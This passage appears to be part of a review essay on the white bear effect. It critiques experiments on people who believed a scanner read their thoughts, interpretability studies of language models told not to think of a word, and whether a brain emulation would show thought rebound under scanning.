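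Sillence points out that nobody measured whether participants believed the story about the shocks. Their existing tendency toward thought–action fusion was unrelated to how many apple thoughts they had, how uncomfortable they felt or how often they pressed the button. That suggests the situation mattered more than personality, although a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in a group of 19.

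#### The same scanner with and without a penalty

Myers and Wells (2013), in *An experimental manipulation of metacognition*, ran a better-controlled version. They recruited 32 students with many obsessional symptoms and 32 with few, and told all of them that an EEG could sense activity that thoughts of drinking cause in the hypothalamus. Half of each group were told that such thoughts might set off an unpleasant noise. The other half were told that they might hear the noise but that their thoughts would have nothing to do with it. The two halves therefore differed only in whether they were told their thoughts could trigger the noise.

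InThinking's *Myers and Wells (2013)*, a revision guide, describes the procedure in more detail. The students put on an electrode cap and watched three short clips about drinking water while the researcher pretended to check the readings. Then they sat and thought for four minutes. Nobody told them to avoid thoughts of drinking. Afterwards they reported how often they had thought about drinking. A check suggested that they had believed the story equally in every condition.

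| Students | Noise tied to thoughts of drinking | Noise unrelated to thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Many obsessional symptoms | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| Few obsessional symptoms | 5.75 | 5.0 |

Among students with many obsessional symptoms, those who faced the penalty had about twice as many intrusions as those who did not, and Myers and Wells found this difference significant. Among the other students, the penalty made little difference. But the two groups that faced the penalty had similar numbers of intrusions, and much of the contrast comes from the unusually low count of 3.3 among the obsessional students who did not face it. With about 16 students in each group, that low count could be partly luck.

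The penalty made students in both groups try harder to control thoughts of drinking, but the effort had no visible benefit for the less obsessional students. They had nothing else to do for four minutes, so they should have had attention to spare. Worry about the noise may have used up some of it, or they may not have tried very hard. InThinking also reports that these students found their thoughts more distressing when the noise was unrelated to those thoughts. People who don't tend to obsess may find a penalty easier to bear when they can hope to avoid it than when it comes at random.

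This is the best evidence available that tying a penalty to a thought can make the thought more frequent, at least in some people. But Wells created the theory that the experiment tested and also took part in the study of negative thoughts described above, so replications from other laboratories would help. The experiment also had no group without a scanner, so we can't tell from the figures of 3.3 and 5.0 whether believing in the scanner by itself raised or lowered intrusions.

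#### Children and the helmet

Sillence varied children's belief that a device responded to their thoughts, while keeping the threat the same. She gave 85 children aged 9 to 11 a helmet and asked them to turn pictures on a computer red by thinking. The pictures turned red for half of them. She then told all the children that certain thoughts might damage the computer, and gave them a button to press if they were worried that theirs had.

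The children who had seen the helmet seem to work reported more effort to control their thoughts. They were no more anxious, felt no more responsible, and did not press the button reliably more often. So when children are given the same warning, seeing a machine appear to respond to thoughts can make them try harder to control their own. However, the helmet seemed to let their thoughts act on the world, which is more than a scanner does. Sillence's study supports the first step, from believing in a device to trying to control one's thoughts, but it does not show that the effort backfires, because she did not count unwanted thoughts.

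#### When the feared link is real

Researchers have mainly studied the belief that thoughts can be dangerous as a mistake. Rassin, Muris and colleagues (2000), in *Relationships between thought-action fusion, thought suppression, and obsessive-compulsive symptoms*, gave questionnaires to 173 psychology undergraduates. The answers were consistent with this belief leading people to suppress thoughts, and suppression leading to symptoms of OCD. That would be worrying for anyone whose thoughts are monitored, but questionnaires can't establish which came first. People may suppress thoughts more because the thoughts already trouble them.

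Sillence also describes a study by Zucker and colleagues in which people who had learned about thought–action fusion were less anxious after writing a sentence meant to provoke it. Clinicians can reassure people in this way because thinking about a car crash does not cause one. If a scanner really does trigger a penalty when it detects a thought, the person is right to believe that the thought has consequences, so treatments that work by correcting that belief would have no false belief to address.

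### Watching what people say

Long before experimenters pretended to read thoughts with an EEG, they punished people for saying certain words. In McGranahan's 1940 study of forbidden colour words, the experimenter really could hear what people said, but not what they thought, so they were free to think of red as long as they said something else.

People still named colours under threat of electric shock, so a threat is not enough to prevent errors. But the threat may not have caused the errors, since people might have named just as many colours without it. Showing that it did would require comparing people under threat with people given the same instruction and no threat.

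Secrecy also involves an outside listener. Wegner and Lane wrote about it in *The cognitive consequences of secrecy* (1995), and Slepian and colleagues include secrecy among the areas where research has found harm from suppression. A man planning a surprise party for his wife only has to keep quiet about it, but he might start to suppress the thought if he worries that thinking about the party will make him blurt something out.

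If the man expects a scanner to reveal his thoughts, keeping quiet is not enough to protect his secret. He has to control the thoughts themselves for as long as the scan lasts. This is the strongest reason to expect more suppression under a scanner than under ordinary secrecy, but it is an inference, because none of these studies compared people hiding the same secret from a listener and from a supposed mind-reader.

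### When the situation takes the blame

Being watched could also help. Förster and Liberman's motivational account predicts that suppression is easier when people have an outside cause to blame, a prediction that Slepian and colleagues tested. A scanner is an obvious outside cause.

In the first of three studies, 32 undergraduates spent five minutes making a mark each time they thought about being evaluated. Half tried to avoid such thoughts, and half could think of anything. The researchers called it a pilot study to make the session feel less like a test. The suppressors averaged 9.47 thoughts of evaluation and the others 4.82, a significant difference (p = .03). The study was small but had an appropriate comparison group, and it is another case of immediate enhancement.

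In the second study, 30 undergraduates suppressed thoughts of evaluation. The researchers told some that any difficulty showed a wish to think about evaluation, and told the rest that it came from being in a situation where people judge them. The first group had 9.00 intrusions and the second had 5.06. Every participant got one of these explanations, so the study can't show whether blaming the situation helped or blaming oneself did harm. But 5.06 is close to the free thinkers' figure in the first study, and 9.00 is close to the suppressors', which suggests that blaming the situation helped. This compares two separate samples, so it is only a hint.

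The third study tested people who really were being judged. For a few minutes, 212 undergraduates either suppressed or concentrated on a topic, which was evaluation for some and communication, a topic unrelated to the situation, for others. They then memorised a nine-digit number and named the colours of words as quickly and accurately as they could. At the end, 94% described the session as some kind of test of ability or performance. The researchers analysed 195 of the participants.

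| Topic and instruction | Time to name the colour of "evaluation" | Time to name the colour of "communication" |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress evaluation | 697 ms | 680 ms |
| Concentrate on evaluation | 672 ms | 704 ms |
| Suppress communication | 715 ms | 730 ms |
| Concentrate on communication | 684 ms | 675 ms |

People suppressing thoughts of communication were 55 milliseconds slower on that word than people concentrating on it, a significant difference. The 25-millisecond difference for evaluation was not significant. Slepian and colleagues concluded that suppressing thoughts of evaluation worked better because the setting offered an excuse.

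That conclusion is too strong, because a significant gap and a non-significant gap may not differ reliably from each other. The reported statistics imply that the two gaps differ by about 30 milliseconds, with a standard error of about 36, which is well within chance. Comparing each target word with the other word points the opposite way. People suppressing evaluation were slower on "evaluation" than on "communication", while people concentrating on it were faster, and the two differences add up to about 49 milliseconds. The same sum for the topic of communication is about 24. Slepian and colleagues prefer to compare suppressing and concentrating directly, as earlier studies did, but the evidence that the setting protected anyone depends on that choice, which makes it fragile.

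They also mention that suppressing a topic that doesn't fit the situation might take more effort. That is a harder way to explain the second study, because everyone in it had the same topic in the same situation. So there is some evidence, mostly from 30 people, that having an excuse reduces intrusions, and less evidence that being judged provides the excuse.

Koster, Rassin and colleagues (2003), in *The paradoxical effects of suppressing anxious thoughts during imminent threat*, found that after suppressing anxious thoughts while a threat was near, people reported more anxiety and more frequent anxious thoughts, although the thoughts did not last longer. A looming threat is as good an excuse for anxious thoughts as a test is for thoughts of evaluation, yet the thoughts increased. Both findings could be true, since Slepian and colleagues studied the period of suppression and Koster and colleagues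 studied the period after it. An excuse might help people suppress a thought during a scan without preventing a rebound afterward.

An excuse would also do less for someone facing a penalty. A woman who blames the scanner for her thoughts of apples may stop wondering whether she secretly wants to think about them, but she will still expect the punishment. Her excuse should help most with thoughts that the scanner brings up, such as the thought that someone is judging her, and less with an unrelated target that nobody has mentioned.

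### An alarm at each hit

The students in the 1987 experiment rang their own bell, so they had always noticed the thought before they heard the sound. An alarm controlled by a scanner could ring for thoughts the person had barely registered. Each ring would bring the target thought back to mind, and the person would have to push it away again.

The damage depends on how often an alarm sets off another target thought. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man under a silent scanner would have three bear thoughts in five minutes. If the scanner instead rings at every bear thought, and each ring has a 50% chance of causing another, those three thoughts lead to an average of 1.5 more, which lead to 0.75 more, and so on, for an average total of six. In general, the total is n ÷ (1 − r), where n is the number of thoughts he would have had anyway and r is the chance that a ring causes another.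 At r = 0.8, the total is 15. As r approaches 1, the total grows until he spends the whole session thinking about bears.

If the scanner also rings twice when he is not thinking of bears, each false alarm has the same 50% chance of making him think of them, and the total rises from six to eight. A scanner sensitive enough to pick up the brain activity Giuliano and Wicha recorded during suppression might also ring because of the monitor's own search, and so make him conscious of an idea that had stayed outside awareness.

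If a man trusts an alarm to catch every bear thought, he may also stop checking for them himself, which on Wegner's theory should lower the priming. He would also learn from the alarm which distractions work. But he would probably keep checking if every alarm brought a penalty, because he would want to catch the thought before the scanner did. The fake-scanner experiments can't settle this, since a scanner that detects nothing can't time its alarm to the thought.

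Much of the rest could be tested now. Researchers would need one group that hears about the target and can think of anything, a second that also believes a scanner is reading its thoughts, and a third that believes in both the scanner and a penalty. Comparing the first two groups would show what the scanner does without a penalty. Researchers could feasibly convince people that the scanner works. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which volunteers silently chose a two-digit number and a researcher used a thumb-writing trick to make it seem that a machine had read it. That study measured how much control people felt over their choices, but researchers could use the same trick before a test of intrusions. Everyone should then have a few minutes in which they believe the machine is off and they can think of anything. The apple and drinking experiments counted thoughts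 only while people believed the machine was on, so they provide no evidence about rebound after a scan.

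## Language models told not to think of something

The apple and drinking experiments used fake scanners, but anyone who runs a language model can read its activations. Researchers can tell the model not to think of white bears, then check whether its activations represent white bears anyway. Several groups have done this since 2025, and some liken their results to Wegner's.

### Slips, residue and rebound

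A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it processes all the text so far, including its instructions. If a user asks for a description of the Arctic and adds "do not mention white bears", the instruction can fail in several ways. The model may write about white bears anyway, or the ban may make it more likely to, which this section calls a slip. The description may leave out the bears while the model's activations still represent them, which is called residue. After the user lifts the ban, the idea may also return more strongly than if there had never been one, and only this result is rebound in the psychologists' sense. These definitions concern only what the model writes and what its activations represent, so they apply whether or not the model has thoughts.

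Slips and residue both occur while the ban is in force, so at most they correspond to immediate enhancement. Showing even that requires a comparison with a model that saw the same word without a ban, just as the free-thinking group in a human experiment must also hear about the bear. The papers don't always distinguish immediate enhancement from rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) uses "rebound" for a rise in the probability of a forbidden word while the ban is still in force. None of the studies read for this topic lifts the ban and then measures what happens.

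### Priming without a monitor

In Wegner's theory, a suppressed thought comes back because a monitoring process keeps checking for it. A language model can produce "white bear" after a ban simply because the prompt contains those words. A text that mentions bears once is likely to mention them again, and a model trained to predict text will have learned this. Naming a word therefore primes it, even without a monitor.

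Whether a ban seems to work depends on the prompt it is compared with. Suppose the probability that the next word is "bear" is 1 in 10,000 when the prompt never mentions bears, 1 in 100 when it remarks that some people like white bears, and 1 in 500 when it forbids them. The word is then 20 times more likely under the ban than when the prompt leaves bears out, but five times less likely than after the remark. Only the comparison with the remark isolates the effect of the ban, because both prompts mention bears.

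Two papers from 2024 named this problem after the pink elephant. In *Do Not Think About Pink Elephant!*, Kyomin Hwang and colleagues reported that image generators such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 tend to draw the thing a prompt tells them to leave out. Captions mostly describe what is in a picture, so a generator trained on them has probably seen few cases where a word meant the absence of a thing. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Louis Castricato and colleagues studied the same failure in chatbots. They trained a language model to steer away from a named topic by showing it poor replies alongside corrected ones. It then avoided the topic better than a model without this training that was only instructed to avoid it. Both papers study slips, which priming is enough to explain.

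### Five thousand forbidden words

Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt contains a topic, an instruction not to mention a particular word, and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. For example, one prompt contains a request to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, followed by text about cows and pigs. The added text was related to the topic, grammatical but with almost no content, or a restatement of earlier parts of the prompt. The researchers then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

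They measured the effect in bits, where each additional bit doubles the probability. Their baseline was the word's average probability after the longest stretches of text, reasoning that the ban had worn off by then. In eight of the nine models, the word was more probable soon after the ban than at baseline. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with related text, the rise averaged 2.8 bits over the whole range of lengths (counting any falls as zero), which makes the word about seven times as probable. With restatements, it averaged only 0.3 bits. GPT-OSS-20B showed hardly any rise.

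They conclude that related text produces the strongest effect and repetition the weakest. This holds for Llama but not consistently for the other models. By the same average, related text had the largest effect in five of the nine models, and in Bloom-560M repetition had a slightly larger effect than related text (4.35 against 4.26 bits).

The baseline is a bigger problem. The early and late measurements both follow the same ban, so they compare a word the prompt named recently with a word it named long ago. A word the prompt had praised would probably show the same pattern. A neutral condition left out the ban, but removing "do not mention sheep" from a prompt also removes the word "sheep". Mann and colleagues describe no condition that names the word without forbidding it.

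Mann and colleagues say in their abstract that the effect intensifies with longer distracting text, but their detailed results mostly show it fading. In the eight models with a clear effect, it had dropped to half its peak before the text reached the 25th percentile of the lengths they tried. Priming should also fade as the name gets further back in the text. The researchers call the extra text cognitive load, which stretches the term, because a model passes every token through the same layers however much text came before. The filler mainly puts distance between the ban and the measurement.

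#### The attention heads

Mann and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that produce the effect. These models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and over 1,000 heads. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time and recorded how the probability of the forbidden word changed.

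About 27% of the heads raised the word's probability, 30% lowered it, and the rest made little difference. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total effect. The strongest suppressing heads were in layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads were in layers 12 to 17. Mann and colleagues describe this as an internal struggle in which the model suppresses the word and then partly reverses the suppression.

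An attention head that copies recent words forward would raise the probability of "sheep" after any sentence with sheep in it. To show that an amplifying head's effect depends on the ban, one would have to disable the head again on a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding the word, and find a smaller change. Without this test, the map shows which heads matter when a prompt contains a forbidden word, but not whether they matter because the word is forbidden.

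### A word the text leaves out

Residue is harder to see, since the written text may seem to follow the instruction perfectly. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's activations whether a given idea is present. A probe's score runs from 0 to 1.

The experiments used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and self-harm, and 136 everyday contexts. A prompt such as "describe an arctic environment" was used alone or with an added instruction that asked for a white bear, forbade a white bear, forbade "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", or forbade flowers. Most of the work was on Llama-3.1-8B.

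Halfway up the model's layers, the average probe score at tokens associated with the concept was 0.26 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.83 when it forbade the concept, and 0.90 when it asked for it. The score also fell between 0.26 and 0.90 when the prompt used a description to forbid the concept, and two other models showed the same pattern.

| Model | Concept absent | Forbidden by description | Requested |
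|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati took the strong claim about humans to be that suppressing an idea makes it more accessible than mentioning it does. They say their results don't consistently support this, and that the idea instead persists under suppression at a reduced level.

They are right about the persistence, but their comparison doesn't quite test the claim made about humans. Their "mention" condition instructs the model to put a white bear in the description, so it corresponds to the people told to think of the bear. People who suppress the thought without a mental load also fall well below that group, so the ordering in the table can't show whether the ban itself made the bear more likely to appear. Testing that would require a prompt that mentions a bear without asking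 the model to include or avoid it.

Describing the banned thought instead of naming it was meant to show that the probe wasn't just detecting the word, and it does. But a phrase like "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" makes readers think of a polar bear, and a model can make the same connection. The idea remains in the prompt, so priming still explains the score.

In a few early layers, the forbidden concept did score above the requested one. The biggest case came from reading only the last token at layer 3, where the forbidden concept scored 0.67, the requested one 0.37 and the absent one 0.39. I would not rely much on this result, because in their sample prompts the ban ends with "white bear" and the request ends with "in the description", so the last token is closer to the mention of the bear in the forbidden case. They also reported this layer because the gap between forbidden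 and absent was largest there.

#### Whether the idea leaks into the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that texts written under a ban never named the concept, compared with 10% of texts written with no instruction and 48% of texts that were supposed to include it. The zero is probably partly due to their method, since they dropped texts that named the forbidden concept from the analyses of suppression. Their table counts 375 texts under the ban and 408 in each of the other two conditions. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the real rate was about 8%, not much below the rate with no instruction.

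They then compared the meaning of each text with the concept. Similarity was 0.284 under the ban and 0.275 with no instruction, a small but significant difference that they read as the suppressed idea leaking out. For example, a model that may not mention self-harm will write about crisis management. But when the prompt forbade something unrelated, as in the flowers condition, similarity to the original concept was 0.299, reliably higher than when it forbade the concept itself. Any ban seems to shift the text a little, and a ban on bears shifts it less towards bears than a ban on flowers does. The dropped texts complicate this comparison too, because they would have raised the similarity for the ban on the concept. On balance, there is little evidence here that forbidding an idea pushes a model's writing towards it.

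### Copying a sentence while not thinking of aquariums

When a model writes freely, its own words also become part of its input, so writing about sea ice makes it more likely to think of polar bears. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, measured how much this matters by asking models to shift their own activations in a given direction. The models could do this to some extent when the researchers supplied a random sentence, but the effect was much smaller than when the models chose their own words.

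Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided the problem by holding the output constant. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he asked Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about a word, such as "aquariums". In other trials he asked them not to think about it. He had already found a direction in the activations that represents each word, by recording the activations when a prompt asks about the word and subtracting the average for other words. As the models copied the sentence, he measured how closely their activations lined up with the word's direction.

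Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. In Claude Opus 4.1 the signal died away by the final layer, where the model chooses its next word, but in the older Claude 3 models it lasted to the end. Prompts that attached an outcome to the thought, such as a reward for thinking about aquariums, had much the same effect as direct instructions.

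The baseline was the average signal for unrelated words, so the remaining signal in the "don't think" trials shows that a word in the prompt leaves more trace than unrelated words do. Lindsey also tried prompts that mentioned the word without giving an instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between these positive and negative versions was much smaller than the gap between the instructions, or there was none. This is a good control for his own question because it means that the gap comes from the instruction and not from the word "don't" alone. Comparing the signal after "don't think about aquariums" with the signal after "I often think about aquariums" could also answer the white-bear question, but his analysis only compares the paired versions.

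Lindsey proposes a mechanism that he calls speculative. Some attention heads probably attend to all earlier tokens to some degree, and so carry a trace of "aquariums" to every later position, even when the model is told not to think of them. A separate process may mark the word as more or less worth attending to, depending on the instruction. On this account, the remaining trace is ordinary priming that the instruction has reduced but not eliminated, and no process searches for aquariums.

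A similar test on a model that handles images had the same result. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the name of the pictured object, while instructed either to imagine another concept or not to think about that concept. In the relevant layers, 95% to 99% of concepts were more strongly represented under "imagine" than under "do not think". Both instructions name the concept, so priming alone would have made the representations equally strong. The instruction evidently affected the model in the intended direction.

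#### Twenty-five open models

The Claude models are not open to outsiders, so a follow-up on models that anyone can download is especially useful. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) ran the copying task on 25 such models, ranging from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters. For each model, they used 50 sentences and 10 concepts, and compared each instruction with the same copying task and no instruction. They expressed the differences in standard deviations of the no-instruction signal.

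Telling models to "think about" a concept had very large effects in most of them, nearly 14 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B. Telling them "do not think about" it mostly returned the concept to about its level when no one had mentioned it.

| Model | Rise under "think about" | Fall under "do not think about" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.52 | −0.30 |
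| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 |

A negative number in the last column means that the concept stayed above the no-instruction level. At least six of the 25 models had a negative number, though all six numbers are small. Gemma 4 31B is the only model that pushed the concept well below the no-instruction level. The scores somewhat overstate suppression because each comes from the layer where suppression worked best, so a model with no ability to suppress would tend to get a small positive score. In the six models with negative scores, the concept stayed above the no-instruction level even at that layer.

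This looks milder than what Lindsey found, partly because the measures differ. Lindsey recorded only the direction of the activations, while Kowalski and colleagues also took their size into account. In the later layers of Gemma 3 27B, the activations pointed more towards the forbidden concept under a ban than with no instruction, but they were also smaller overall, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. So whether the idea remains depends on the measure, and which measure matters depends on whether later layers respond to the mix of ideas or to the amount of each.

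The residue was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that these tokens take little work to copy, which leaves the model capacity for something else. A model does not pause at a comma, and there is no evidence yet linking this effect to the pauses in which the students in the 1987 study thought of bears.

#### A plain mention

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) briefly includes the control that the white-bear question needs. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a set of activations would on average make a model more likely to say, now or later. When Claude models were told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence that mentioned no fruit, the lens could pick out "orange".

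With no instruction, the target almost never reached the top of the list. It did so in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to "think about" it, and much less often when told to "ignore" it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the white bear experiment, since telling the model to ignore the idea still brought it up more than giving no instruction.

The prompt with no instruction, however, doesn't name the idea. The researchers add that a bare mention of a concept can prime it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Since "ignore" left the concept well below the level of "focus", it must also have left it below the level a bare mention can reach. A bare mention is the condition that corresponds to a free-thinking group, so on that comparison the instruction to ignore worked and there is no immediate enhancement. This conclusion rests on a single remark about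 phrasings, and some mentions may prime a concept less. The researchers also found that "don't think about" suppresses a concept less well than "ignore" does, so whether the classic wording also falls below a bare mention remains open.

### What would show a monitor

The experiments so far can be explained by two effects. Naming a word primes it, and the instruction to avoid the word partly reduces that priming. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may also have to keep a representation of a concept in order to avoid it, so that it can check each candidate word. That would be a monitor in Wegner's sense, at least in that it watches for the unwanted concept.

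There is weak evidence that language models monitor for a thought they have been told to avoid. Gurnee and colleagues report that in one task a model needed its early-layer representation of a concept to avoid mentioning it, but not to name it, so the representation was not simply left over. They also found that in models trained to act as assistants, the word "damn" appeared in the lens when the model failed to suppress a thought. Ramnauth and Scassellati found a few attention heads in the middle layers of Llama that attended more to a name when the prompt banned it than when the prompt asked for it. The strongest of these heads, in layer 14, also attended more to the name when it was banned than when something else was, although that comparison used seven pairs of prompts.

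A "damn" after a lapse suggests that the model registers the lapse. Like the brain's response to mistakes, this doesn't show that monitoring for a thought brings it back. The layer-14 head doesn't show this either, because its attention to the forbidden name may help keep the name out of the text.

Kowalski and colleagues came close to testing Wegner's prediction about load when they had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. As the problems got harder, accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, the extra signal for the concept shrank a little, and the signals for concepts that nobody had mentioned rose. Wegner's theory predicts something similar for people who concentrate under load, so the result is suggestive, though harder algebra could disturb the activations for many other reasons. The researchers varied difficulty only for "think about". Repeating the experiment with "do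 not think about" would address suppression directly and should require only a small change.

These are the results that would separate the two explanations:

| Test | If naming the word only primes it | If a monitor also primes it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the word with and without a ban, during harder and harder tasks | The ban never leaves more of the idea than a plain mention | Past some difficulty, the ban leaves more than a plain mention |
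| Move the name further back in the text | The idea fades about as fast with a ban as without | The idea lasts longer while the ban stands |
| On a hard task, disable the parts that respond only to bans | The idea stays the same or gets stronger | The idea gets weaker |

The plain mention needs some care because an instruction marks a word as important, and that emphasis alone could raise the signal. A fair control would draw equal attention to the word without forbidding it, for example by remarking that "aquariums" has nine letters. The last test is the most informative because a researcher can remove the monitor and see whether the harm goes away. This test can't be done in people, since nobody can switch off only a person's monitor.

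Rebound can only be tested in a period after the ban. The closest test in these studies is another instruction from Kowalski and colleagues, which told models to think about a concept only at the end of the sentence. The signal climbed steeply over the final third and was higher than under a plain "think about" instruction. This roughly resembles the 1987 group that suppressed first and expressed afterwards. But "only at the end" also directs the model to the end, which "think about" does not, so the extra signal may just come from following the instruction. The prompt also didn't forbid the concept earlier in the sentence.

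A proper test of rebound would give a model two passages to copy. One prompt would forbid thoughts of aquariums during the first passage and allow any thought during the second. A control prompt would mention aquariums equally often and in the same places but forbid nothing. Researchers would then compare how strongly the model's activations represent aquariums during the second passage. Unlike in human experiments, the ban stays in the model's input after the experimenter lifts it, so a stronger signal could mean only that the model is still processing the old instruction. Researchers could check by blocking the attention heads from reading the ban during the second passage. If the difference survived, copying under the ban would have left a trace in the activations of the first passage. A copying task can't test negative cueing, though, because the model never has to find its own distracters.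 To test that, the model would have to write the first passage itself.

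## Whether an emulated human mind would rebound under scanning

A language model may go on representing a forbidden idea only because the prompt named it. An emulation would also have whatever the copied person used to keep thoughts out, including a monitor, if people have one. That makes it the digital mind most likely to rebound. Nobody seems to have published an argument that it would, let alone a test, so the case has to draw on claims from psychology, neuroscience and philosophy:

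- People who suppress a thought have it more often afterwards.
- They do so because of how the human brain is organised, and an emulation copies that organisation.
- The scanned emulation knows the target thought, tries to suppress it, and is either under cognitive load or later free to stop trying.
- The intrusions are distressing.

If all of these hold, an emulated person under a scanner would experience rebound. But the argument conflates immediate enhancement, which cognitive load should cause, with rebound, which can only occur after the instruction to suppress the thought ends. An emulation could easily show one effect without the other.

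### Whether there is a rebound to copy

People may hardly rebound at all, and a faithful copy of someone who doesn't rebound won't either. Wang and colleagues found a small average effect that nearly vanished when they gave larger studies more weight, and Niczyporuk's recent retest found none.

The argument still supports a weaker claim, that an emulation would rebound as much as the person it copies would have. This claim is also more useful, because the average over many strangers may not describe the one person an emulation copies. Purdon (2020), a clinical psychologist, calls the results on suppression highly inconsistent and thinks researchers need to consider people's history with a thought and their motivation to suppress it. Student volunteers usually have no history with white bears, but an emulation of a man who has spent ten years trying not to think about an affair would start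 with that history.

Nobody knows whether such a history makes a rebound more likely. The limited evidence on personal thoughts leans against it, since Mamat and Anderson found no rebound when people blocked their own fears. The evidence that suppression backfires under mental load is somewhat better but still thin.

### What an emulation has to copy

An emulation behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's inner workings, whereas a simulation reproduces only the outward results (Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation*, 2008). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked the model about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, but an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary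 model could also write a convincing account of failing to suppress a thought, and that account would be no evidence of whether the diarist rebounds.

Sandberg and Bostrom list several standards of success, and different parts of the argument need different ones.

| Claim about the emulation | Standard it must meet | What that standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| It rebounds as people in general do | Species-generic emulation | The full range of typical human behaviour and learning |
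| It rebounds with this person's secret | Individual emulation | Most of that person's memories and skills |
| It suffers | Mind emulation | Subjective states of the same kind as the brain would have had |

They also rank models by detail, from 1 (large functional modules) to 11 (quantum interactions between molecules). When they polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. A level 4 model tracks when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. Two participants hoped a coarser model would do, and two suspected that early emulations would need to include protein complexes.

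All of them assumed that details below some scale don't matter. Someone emulating an old computer can ignore the currents in its chips, because only the bits affect what the machine does. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks it.

#### Copying the capacity to learn

Rebound from negative cueing requires new links between distracters and the target thought, which the brain presumably stores by changing some synapses. An emulation with fixed synapses could not store them. It might still hold the instruction in its ongoing activity, search for distracters and fail to suppress the thought under load. It might therefore show immediate enhancement but no rebound from negative cueing.

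A copy without plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change with use, could still meet a published standard. In the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues say that a minimal brain emulation must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses and a variety of cell types. It must also use at least a simple model of each neuron and run on the timescale on which neurons fire. They do not list plasticity, but they intend the list only as a minimum and treat faithfulness as a separate matter.

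The best objection to the claim that an emulation copies the relevant organisation is that a wiring map doesn't contain it. The neuroscientist Randal Koene told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in an interview that the 2008 roadmap dealt almost entirely with acquiring data on structure. It did not explicitly address system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from how it behaves. Koene considers that problem fundamental to deciding how much detail an emulation needs. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute also concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't hold enough information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. According to *ApproxBrain* (2026), a wiring diagram shows which connections exist but not which neurons are enough to carry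 out a given computation.

Two synapses might look the same under a microscope but strengthen at different speeds, and negative cueing, and so rebound, would depend on the speed. But a copy that got the speeds wrong would have trouble remembering the start of a conversation, so few people would accept it as a copy of the person. An emulation good enough to pass as someone for a week must learn as that person ordinarily does, and it would be odd if it lacked only the part that produces rebound. The possibility that a scan would miss these speeds is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that anyone will build such an emulation soon than to doubt that it would rebound.

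#### The state of the technology

Nobody is close to copying a human brain. To map its synapses, researchers have to fix the brain chemically after death, slice it and image the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had checked the tracing of only 104 when the researchers released the data. Images of an entire human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would take up at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

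Recording what the neurons do is harder still, since it requires a living brain. During operations, surgeons have recorded up to about 100 neurons at a time with a single probe, typically for 10 to 20 minutes. Researchers could hardly learn from such recordings how one person's 86 billion neurons respond to an instruction not to think about white bears.

Work on flies is much further along. Shiu and colleagues used the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain to model more than 127,000 neurons. The only adjustable number was the overall strength of the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91% of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, agreed with experiments.

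Existing human-scale simulations do not copy any particular person's brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region should have and how likely regions were to connect, then generated the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain. The model reproduces a brain at rest, in normal and epileptic versions. It has no memories to suppress and could not learn to associate, for example, a light switch with the thought of a bear. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation "likely a few decades away".

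### How an emulation differs from a volunteer

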